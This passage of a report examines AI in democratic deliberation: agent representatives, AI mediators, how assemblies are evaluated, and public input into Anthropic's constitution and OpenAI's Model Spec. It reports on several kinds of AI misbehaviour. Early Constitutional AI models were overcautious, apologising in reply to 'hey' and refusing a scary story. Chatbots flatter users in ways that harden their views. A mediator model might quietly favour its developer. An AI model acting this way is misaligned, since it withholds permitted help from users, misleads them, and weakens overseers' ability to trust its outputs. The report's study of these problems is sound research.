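The researchers then recruited Americans from an online panel and published their hypotheses in advance. Each of the 746 people included in the results tried three processes in random order, on different AI topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves alongside four agents playing imaginary people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

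On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6, being represented by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The study also reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

The percentage also depends on the measure of satisfaction. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how far each process beat the single AI, in standard deviations (a common unit for comparing different scales). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the gap recovered.

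| Measure | Agent | Speaking for oneself | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% figure matches the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. The difference in fairness between using agents and speaking for oneself was small enough to be due to chance.

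Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after sending an agent. But the study had no control group, so some of the change may be noise.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with less cooperative agents tended to like being represented more. Judgements of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for speaking in person, which suggests that people value taking part for its own sake. If so, making agents more accurate would not remove that preference.

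The study's main weakness is that no participant talked to another human. "Speaking for oneself" meant debating with four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up. A discussion with four neighbours might have been much more satisfying, or more awkward. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a human discussion, but they were guessing about an option they had not tried.

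Satisfaction also does not show that an agent represented someone faithfully. A person may enjoy reading a fluent version of their opinion and not notice that the agent gave up the point they cared about most. Researchers could test faithfulness better by asking people to answer some questions privately after the interview and comparing their answers with the agent's predictions. In the simulated experiments, a language model played the person whom the agent represented, so those results provide little evidence of how well agents understand real people.

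### The case for AI assistance

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate but should not speak for them. They write that at present a few hundred people can deliberate properly, while everyone else can at best submit a comment. Software could prompt people to reflect, group thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per participant. It could also translate, which would have helped many members of the Global Assembly.

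Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot asked people to explain their views without giving them any new information, and extreme positions softened. In another, AI suggestions for rewording messages improved political conversations without changing anyone's views on policy. They accept that these results come from carefully designed settings and do not prove that the tools work reliably elsewhere. All three also worked on Deliberation.io, one of the platforms they recommend, which Washington, D.C., has used.

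They oppose agent representatives because the benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and willingness to reconsider, come from taking part. They are also wary of AI that writes consensus statements, and prefer software such as Polis, which finds agreement among statements people have written. This is a sensible default, but it would rule out a compromise that no participant had thought of. Letting a model draft one seems acceptable if participants can amend the draft and vote against it. Agents are harder to defend because the person represented misses a discussion that might have changed their mind, though the case for using one is stronger when that person would otherwise have had no say.

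### Bias, flattery and lost contact

Models tend to express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to research that Enríquez and colleagues review. They also cite a study by Zhu and others in which AI summaries consistently underrepresented minority views. The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight, but unlike an ordinary summarizer, it predicts every participant's ranking and collects their critiques. Its predictions could still be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors.

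Chatbots also tend to flatter users by agreeing with them. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues describe, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people thought they were unbiased. An agent that flattered someone during the interview could harden their opinion before the discussion began. The person would probably report high satisfaction, which is another reason not to judge agents by that measure.

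Some critics worry more about the loss of human contact. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Private mediation spares people the pressure of disagreeing in public, but it gives them little chance to build trust. Strangers can agree on the wording of a safety test without trusting one another, but they may need trust to agree on a slowdown that would deprive some of them of new medicines or higher incomes, because those who lose out are more likely to accept the result if they have met the others and felt heard. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* assesses eleven possible uses of AI and advises organisers to proceed cautiously. Translation and note-taking seem safe places to start, since members can notice mistakes and still talk to one another.

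### When the mediator's maker has a stake

An AI company has an interest in the outcome of any debate about AI, and its model may write the conclusions. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, a Google model acted as the Policy Writer for budgets that included higher taxes on AI companies and making companies pay when criminals use their AI for cyberattacks. The study did not test whether the model favoured Google, and there is no evidence that it did, but participants would find it hard to notice a slight bias in each draft.

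Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This would make the conflict worse. A company could show the agents its safety records and announce that the agents of 1,000 citizens had approved a release. The citizens could not check the evidence or learn why their agents had accepted it.

Organisers could give the same opinions to models from several developers, including an open model run by an independent body, and publish any differences between the drafts. Using only a rival company's model would not be enough, because AI companies share some interests, such as avoiding a tax on AI. Organisers could also test a mediator by giving it the same demands about a chemical company and about its own developer. If it wrote firm rules for the chemical company but softer ones for its developer, they would know not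 to use it.

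## How can we tell whether a process worked?

Evaluators have to ask four separate questions: did the participants resemble the public, did they discuss the subject well, does the published result reflect what they thought, and did anyone act on it? An assembly can succeed on the first three and still write a report that no minister reads.

### Who should evaluate, and when

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) sets minimum standards for evaluation. It recommends independent evaluators, particularly for processes of four days or more, and accepts feedback from members and organisers for shorter events. Independent evaluators should have no stake in the policy and no part in designing or running the process. By this definition, the analysis of Meta's forums was not independent, because the Stanford lab that ran them also analysed the results.

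Organisers should appoint outside evaluators while they are still designing the process, so that the evaluators can examine how the question and briefing are chosen. The evaluators then observe the sessions, including some small groups, and survey members before they go home, when most will still answer. At agreed dates afterwards, the evaluators check whether the commissioning body has responded. They should cover long-term effects in a later report, so that waiting to measure them does not delay the main one.

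Few processes meet this standard. The OECD found that 67% relied on members' own reports and only 7% had an independent evaluation.

### Did the participants resemble the public?

For traits such as age and education, evaluators compare members with the census. The German climate assembly of 2021 would have needed about 19 more people with the lowest school qualification among its 160 members to match the population. For a trait with several categories, evaluators can add up the differences and halve the total. Suppose 50% of members have a degree, 35% a vocational qualification and 15% neither, while the figures for the population are 35%, 40% and 25%. The differences are 15, 5 and 10 points, and half their sum is 15, so in a group of 40, six seats would have to go to different people for the group to match the population.

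Evaluators can compare members' demographics with a census, but no census records attitudes to AI. To compare attitudes, they can ask members a question from a recent random-sample poll, in the same words and before the first briefing. A panel of 40 can differ widely from the public by chance, so only a large gap suggests that recruitment went wrong. Evaluators should repeat both comparisons for the members who stayed until the final vote. They can also use transcripts to measure how long each group spoke, because a group with half the seats but a tenth of the speaking time has little influence.

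### Scoring the discussion

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, a method for scoring transcripts. Coders pick out the parts of each speech that say what should or should not happen and score them in seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: the speaker talks freely |
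| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the proposal; 2: one complete reason; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the most people; 2b: help for the worst off |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks; 2: at least one positive remark |
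| Respect for other people's demands | 0 to 2, as above |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: belittles them; 2: acknowledges them; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

A member who says that AI companies should publish their safety tests, but gives no reason, scores 0 for level of justification. She scores 1 if she adds "because AI is dangerous" without explaining how publication would reduce the danger. She scores 2 if she also says that outside researchers could then find faults the company had missed.

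Two of the index's developers separately coded 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate and agreed on 91.5% of their judgements. Easy categories raised that figure. The coders agreed completely on participation because nobody in the debate complained of an interruption, but they agreed on the level of justification only 73% of the time. Evaluators should report agreement for each category.

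The index has no pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek, who called it "just a comparative measure". *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* therefore compares a mini-public with a Swiss parliamentary committee's private discussions in the 1990s about a constitutional article on languages, which were some of the best talk in parliament. The comparison is demanding because the committee was not very polarised and wanted a solution that every language group could accept. An assembly on AI could score lower than the committee and still have deliberated well.

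The coding also favours people who argue in the abstract. A conclusion supported only by illustrations scores 1 for justification, so a translator who describes losing her clients to AI would score below an economist who gives one complete argument. Lynn Sanders's objection to deliberation also applies to this way of measuring it.

Coding discussions by hand is slow. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) has language models write and apply the coding rules, and treats agreement between several models as a sign that the rules are reliable. This could make it practical to score thousands of small groups. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so human coders should still check a random sample.

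### Did people reason together?

People can be polite and give good reasons without taking in what others say. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to detect this. Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the subject, known as considerations, and ranks a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, researchers then calculate two correlations, one between their ratings and one between their rankings. Each correlation ranges from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the opposite order).

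If two people see the subject alike, they should want similar policies. If they see it differently, their policies should differ to about the same extent. The index measures how far the group departs from this pattern:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Here is an invented example with three people:

| Pair | Considerations | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
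| Ana and Carl | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the DRI is 0.6. Carl disagrees with the other two, but the score is fairly high because his different preferences match his different view of the subject. Random answers would give a score near 0.

In *How Deliberation Happens* (2023), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues applied the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16 of them. The largest change they describe was in a 12-person citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, where the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Members had agreed about many of the considerations from the start, but misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers had divided them over what to do. Across the forums, group building helped more than any other design feature, especially when members worked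 out their own rules for the discussion.

The DRI depends on which statements the researchers list, so if none concerns loss of control over AI, the index cannot show whether members took it into account. Scores from different questionnaires are not strictly comparable. A group that absorbed a one-sided briefing might also score well, since everyone would be reasoning from the same material. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign that expert framing caused the gains in their forums, but they developed the index, so a test by another team would be more convincing.

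A group can score well on the quality of its discussion without improving much in its reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real assemblies. The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in human assemblies. An evaluator who had only the transcripts would have thought the agents deliberated about as well as people.

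### Satisfied participants and changed minds

Members know whether they felt heard, but most have never attended another assembly to compare theirs with. The Swiss members could have been just as satisfied after a one-sided briefing from friendly hosts, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the briefing was balanced. High fairness ratings for AI agents have the same weakness.

Changes of opinion are also ambiguous evidence that a process worked. They can result from good arguments, but Niemeyer and colleagues point out that groups can push their members towards extremes without any real deliberation. A control group helps show that the event caused a change, but not that the new opinion is better. Someone who hears the strongest case against a slowdown and still wants one may have deliberated very well. Evaluators could instead ask members, before and after the event, to state the best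 argument against their own view, and have people who hold the opposing view judge the answers.

### Checking a summary against the contributions

The OECD says that members should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations and that the report should include views the majority rejected. Evaluators can also compare the report with members' private answers. In Belgium, the two did not match on unemployment.

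Nobody can read every contribution to a large online consultation, so evaluators need a random sample to check how well a summary covers what people said. Suppose 5,000 people comment on slowing AI development. Two readers who did not write the summary take 200 comments at random and decide whether it includes the main point of each. If it includes 160 of those points, estimated coverage is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

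The readers should also calculate coverage for each side. Suppose 150 of the 200 comments support a slowdown and 50 oppose it. If the summary covers 132 of the supporting comments and 28 of the opposing ones, coverage is 88% for supporters but only 56% for opponents. The overall figure of 80% would not show this gap. The readers then look for comments that support each claim in the summary. This catches invented points and exaggerations, such as "most participants" for a view that a quarter of them expressed.

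Summaries written by AI need further checks because a model may give more weight to the comments it processes first. Organisers can run the model several times, shuffling the comments before each run, and see which points disappear. They can also add a few unusual comments to a test copy and check whether the summary includes them. People should judge the results, since a second model might miss the same things as the first.

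Flechtner criticises the Habermas Machine because its ratings show that people accepted a statement, but not that they understood one another's reasons. He proposes using a measure like the DRI to test for that understanding. This is a good objection to calling the process deliberation, but the ratings would still be useful to a minister who only needs wording that most people can accept.

### Did anything change?

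According to the OECD, the commissioning body should respond publicly to the recommendations, preferably by accepting each one or explaining why it won't, and report regularly on its progress with those it accepts. Evaluators compare policy before and after the process and interview the officials responsible.

A new law that matches a recommendation may have been planned before the process began. Officials should therefore give the evaluators a dated list of their plans before the first session. Afterwards, evaluators can sort the recommendations into those the government had already planned, those it rejected with reasons, those it never answered, those that changed a plan, and those that led to something new. Only the last two count as uptake, and even for those, evaluators should ask what else might have influenced the government, such as an election or an accident involving AI.

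### Would another group have reached the same conclusion?

Suppose that 55% of the public would support a proposal if everyone deliberated on it. A random group of 40 would have 22 supporters on average, but it could easily have two fewer by chance, which would leave it without a majority. The table shows the chance that more than half of a group votes in favour.

| Support if everyone deliberated | Random group of 40 | Random sample of 1,000 |
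|---|---|---|
| 55% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 99% | almost 100% |

If support for a proposal is 55%, a group of 40 would tie about 10% of the time and vote against it about 21% of the time. The group would approve it the remaining 68% or so of the time, so two separate assemblies would both approve it in only about 47% of cases. A vote of 22 to 18 therefore shows only that the members were divided. A government should not adopt or reject a policy because of such a vote, but could put the question to a much larger deliberative poll.

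A large majority is less likely than a narrow one to result from chance in who was selected. If the public were evenly divided on a proposal, a random group of 40 would produce 27 or more votes in favour only about 2% of the time. But assemblies vote on many proposals. If the public were evenly divided on each of 20 unrelated proposals, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would get 27 or more votes.

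These calculations assume that members make up their minds independently. In a real assembly, a persuasive speaker can influence the whole room, so two groups may differ by more than chance would suggest. If the correlation between members' votes were just 0.05, a group of 40 would provide only as much information as 14 independent people. The chance that most of the group would back a proposal with 55% support in the population would then fall to about 61%. With the same correlation, 1,000 people in separate groups of ten would provide as much information as about 690 independent people. Recruiting more people helps most if they deliberate in many separate groups.

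The best test of repeatability is to have several groups consider the same question. Uppsala Speaks, a Swedish study of policy on begging, had two deliberating groups and a control group that only answered the survey. Niemeyer and colleagues report that the DRI rose substantially in both deliberating groups but not in the control group, which supports the idea that deliberation improves reasoning. The DRI rose more in the group that had set its own rules and trained in mindfulness than in the group that had only heard a briefing on how to deliberate, but with only one group for each method, the difference may be due to luck. The study also compared only the members' reasoning, not the policies they chose.

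Deliberative polls already divide participants into many parallel groups. Publishing each group's results, without names, would show how much the outcome depended on who was grouped with whom.

Simulated groups would be cheaper than human ones, but AI agents reach consensus far more often than people do. Shao found that between 24% and 57% of the 100 human groups in his study reached full consensus, depending on how he defined it. About a fifth of participants never posted, so a researcher has to decide whether silence counts as agreement. Evaluators should settle such definitions before they see the results.

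### Evaluating ideas about the future

Nobody can yet check whether an assembly's vision of 2045 is accurate, and accuracy may be the wrong standard for a vision of what people want. Evaluators can still test four other qualities.

Coherence means that the members' demands fit together. For example, members who want AI to do most work and also want income tax to pay for pensions should say who will earn the taxable income. Evaluators can list the main demands, check each pair for conflicts and return any they find to the members. They can also use the DRI to check whether the preferences of the group as a whole follow from the considerations.

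Range is how much the participants' views differ. Flechtner measures it by treating each person's survey answers as a point in space and averaging the distance between every pair of points. Human assemblies started at about 18.8 and ended at 17.6, while groups of AI agents started at about 6.5. A small fall after deliberation is normal, but a very low starting figure suggests that the organisers recruited people who already agreed, in which case a unanimous vision from the group means little.

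Randomly assigning participants to different briefings tests how much the briefing affects their views, but an ordinary assembly is too small for this test. With 20 people per briefing, chance alone could produce a gap of about 31 percentage points between groups, compared with about 7 points with 400 people per briefing. If fair briefings lead to very different visions, the commissioning body should publish the visions side by side instead of averaging them.

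Evaluators can test whether opinions are stable by repeating the questions after six months and again after a year. A major accident or a new model would give people good reason to reconsider, so a change need not mean that the original answers were careless. Evaluators should ask why people changed their minds and put the same questions to a comparison group. Knowing when opinions first changed also helps. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) asks participants for their position on a policy at three points, which makes it easier to separate the effect of private reflection from that of the group discussion.

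### How much power did the public have?

A process can pass all these tests and still leave the commissioning body free to ignore the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power an authority hands over, inspired partly by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The right-hand column applies each level to an AI company's release of new models.

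| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, and executives interpret it |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The company applies the assembly's release rules unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company cannot veto the rules |
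| 4 | Starts automatically | Any model above a set capability triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Controls how the process itself works | Public bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at level 1. Anthropic's public consultation on principles for a language model arguably reached the same level. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts because they are binding, but at level 1 for its broader policy advice. By the same reasoning, the Belgian panel was at level 1, since the government had asked for its views but promised nothing specific.

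The level does not measure quality. The Oversight Board has more power than the Community Forums, but nobody designed it to represent the public. The framework therefore also asks about three other things:

- the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative and informed, and whether the process can withstand manipulation
- the authority's ability and commitment to carry out the decision
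- public trust, including whether people know about the process and whether watchdogs monitor it

Handing over more power is not always better, because a company that binds itself to a poor process must then follow a poor decision. The case for handing over power is strongest when a decision, such as which safety tests to run before a release, affects many outsiders who cannot opt out.

Even at level 3, an authority does not have to carry out a decision that is technically or legally impossible. This exception is a weak point. The framework requires a procedure for judging feasibility, but a company that controlled the procedure could declare an expensive safety test infeasible and keep its veto in practice. An independent body should therefore make that judgement.

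Giving an assembly more power may also affect its discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues found that when an issue was complex and organisers had done little group building, the prospect of direct influence on policy could make members' reasoning worse. They suggest that members start to act strategically to get the option they prefer. The researchers defined complex issues as broad, technical and international, and transformative AI is all three. A company planning to make an assembly's decisions on it binding should therefore allow time at the start for members to agree on how they will work together.

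## How does public input change the rules that AI companies write?

AI companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's document is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Each company has consulted about 1,000 people on the contents, then had its staff or research partners turn the answers into rules.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

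In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, described in a 2024 paper of the same name by Huang, Liao and colleagues. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. People qualified only if they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and meaningless statements. But the filter excluded adults who were not following the subject, so the sample resembled the public less than its demographics suggest.

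Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP alone moderated the statements, and only 275 remained. Many of those removed were duplicates or nonsense, but some were proposals that did not fit the format. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anyone. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* mentions another rejected statement, which would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. That may be a bad idea, but it addresses who should have access to AI, and the process had no way to record it.

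The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups. Polis had found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 and they did not know how well training would work with a much longer one. This put the cut-off at 0.723, or roughly 85% agreement in both groups (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). A statement with 95% agreement in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would have scored 0.67 and been excluded, although about 86% of all participants agreed with it.

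The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The cut-off partly answers this objection, since the smaller group could keep a statement out, but it gave no such protection to minorities that Polis did not recognise as a group. The high cut-off also left the constitution without guidance wherever the two groups disagreed. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the model received no instruction on a conflict that users are likely to raise.

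Three people separately merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Anthropic was unsure whether merging them was right, because keeping the duplicates would have given popular ideas more weight. Its own constitution also contains repetition, using the word "harmless" six times.

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which changes the meaning little. But a demand that AI should never control, rule or lead humans became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". If both responses are domineering, the new wording favours the milder one, whereas the participants' wording would have ruled out both.

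Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) presents the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public constitution puts more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. The last 15 of Anthropic's principles mostly concern threats to humanity and signs that an AI wants power, independence or an identity of its own, while the public constitution has only a few principles on these subjects. This is weak evidence that the participants thought these subjects unimportant, because they voted without discussing the risks with one another.

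### Training a model on the public's principles

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model writes two responses to each prompt in a database, and a second model picks the one that better fits a given principle. A third model learns from many of these choices to score responses, and the chatbot is then trained to produce responses that score highly. CIP saw the method as a promising way to include the public because written principles steer a model directly.

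The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the prompts. Anthropic later said that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with them. For example, a principle about disability can't affect training if it isn't relevant to any of the prompts.

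The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. The team corrected this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Neither constitution determined how much less, so staff had to choose a balance between helpfulness and caution that affected every answer.

The two final models had nearly equal abilities:

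| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper describes this gap as barely statistically significant. Its text calls the measure harmlessness but its table calls it harmfulness, so it is not entirely clear which model did better. Either way, most users would hardly notice the difference.

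The models differed more on bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small. The experiment does not show that public authorship reduced the bias, because the two constitutions also differed in length, tone and content. A principle on disability written by staff might have had the same effect.

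In some cases the models' answers reflected their principles. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to give a view. But the public model refused to write a scary story about death, which the researchers linked to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Its proposer may have meant only that a chatbot should not frighten people who have not asked to be frightened.

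Such examples suggest that the constitution had an effect, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Principles can also conflict. The public constitution favors both responses "without filter" and responses that are courteous in every situation, and the researchers left the model to balance the two.

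### Later versions of Claude's constitution

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights, and credited the experiment as the source. The change is small but easy to trace, since members of the public raised something that staff had left out and Anthropic then used it in a commercial product.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different constitution, moving away from a simple list of principles (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) devotes more than 80 pages to the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, so that Claude can use its judgement in situations that no rule anticipates.

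The credits include external reviewers and several Claude models as well as Anthropic's staff. Willison (2026) counted 15 named outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. None of these accounts refers to a public process, so the document seems to be the work of staff and invited experts. Anthropic says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback, but the people who comment are self-selected, as in any open sign-up. Askell and colleagues also say they collect feedback from current Claude models and would like more formal ways of doing so, but they propose no equivalent for the public in that passage.

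The new format, a long essay, makes the 2023 method harder to repeat. In 2023 the researchers could replace a list of 58 sentences with a list of 75, but they could not replace a long essay with votes on short statements. Anthropic could instead ask a mini-public to deliberate on disputed cases, such as when Claude should refuse a request from an adult who understands the danger, and then publish the passages it changed as a result.

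### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

In February 2025 OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input on its Model Spec and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

Participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Spec. The prompts were ones to which people might reasonably want different answers. One, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for "a steamy novella" about honeymooners, with explicit language allowed. Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good response.

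Anthropic's participants wrote rules without seeing how a model would apply them, whereas OpenAI's judged responses and left the rules to the company. Huang and colleagues had recommended showing participants examples, because people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. The lack of examples could explain why Anthropic's participants seemed so united. The median score on the index of polarisation was 0.25, the score a statement gets when 85% of voters agree and 10% disagree. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development could overcome partisan divides, but this agreement may not show that, because hardly anyone would vote against a statement that AI should be kind.

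Specific cases reveal more disagreement, but someone has to work out which rule lies behind each ranking. A participant who ranked an explicit story last might object to explicit writing, or might just have thought the story was bad. The written explanations help distinguish the two.

### Measuring agreement with the Spec

To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a model called the Model Spec Ranker read the document and rank the same four responses. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

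The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it measures how often a participant and the ranker put two of the four responses in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect what people generally like in an answer. OpenAI could measure this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement were still close to 80%, the survey would provide little evidence about whether the public supports the document.

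### From rankings to proposed changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the participants' rankings and explanations that differed from the Spec, then drafted changes to it. The ranker re-ranked the responses under each revised Spec, and the system kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each change.

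The researcher noticed things that the automated system missed, including what people would want from a chatbot when a user hinted at suicide. But as the number of participants grows, the automated system can still read everything and a researcher cannot. The system's proposals depend on how one model interprets the Spec, and it could select a change that fits the surveyed prompts but works badly on others.

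OpenAI distinguished between clarifications to its Model Spec, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended but the wording was unclear, and changes of principle. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking ones. The public can therefore influence a model's tone more easily than the limits on what it may do.

The research team then continued to revise the proposals during internal review. Reviewers considered participants' preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, the update affected guidelines on political content.

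OpenAI's reasons for not adopting some proposals mainly concern political persuasion and erotica. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they did not have to consider how someone could use a permissive rule to manipulate voters on a large scale, or weigh a preference for erotica against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes needed further deliberation and expert input.

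These are good reasons not to copy survey results into a rulebook, but they arise partly from the survey's design. A deliberative poll could have explained the risk of mass persuasion to participants and then asked the question again. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

### OpenAI's process since the survey

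OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company now revises the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024, and mentions feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. But its summary does not separate the effects of these sources, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from a representative group and how much from people who complained.

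OpenAI also released a set of tests to check whether its models follow the Spec. These tests matter for public input because changing the text has no effect if the model doesn't follow it. The company says that training can lag behind the Spec and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it. An evaluator would therefore have to check whether a preference expressed in the survey changed the Spec, and whether the model then behaves accordingly.

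### Borrowed legitimacy

A critic could say that these exercises let a company present its rules as democratic while still making every decision itself. Staff chose the participants, the question and the method of analysis, and could reject any result. On the Democracy Levels scale, both exercises informed decisions without transferring any power.

The invitation to the 2023 experiment gives this charge some support. It said that the company would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Participants could reasonably have expected more influence than they had. The rules instructed only an experimental chatbot, and when Anthropic updated Claude's constitution, it credited the experiment with only one principle, on disability rights.

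The companies first argue that consulting people is better than not consulting them. Anthropic ran the experiment because its developers had an outsized role in choosing Claude's values, and OpenAI says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Both describe their work as preliminary and have published their data. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the American public, and OpenAI admits that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. The mistakes the companies admit suggest that publicity was not their only aim.

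OpenAI's account of its review suggests a second reply, that a company must be able to reject proposals because it can see dangers that participants cannot. This justifies a veto, but the company need not hold it alone. An independent panel could decide whether a proposal is too dangerous, or the company could take its objection back to the participants and publish their answer.

Neither exercise was a hard test of the companies' willingness to listen, because participants in both largely supported the companies' existing rules, and a principle on disability rights is easy to adopt. A company would show that willingness more clearly by agreeing to a public request that reduced its revenue, such as making its chatbot encourage lonely users to log off.

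### Whether to build it, how fast, and who profits

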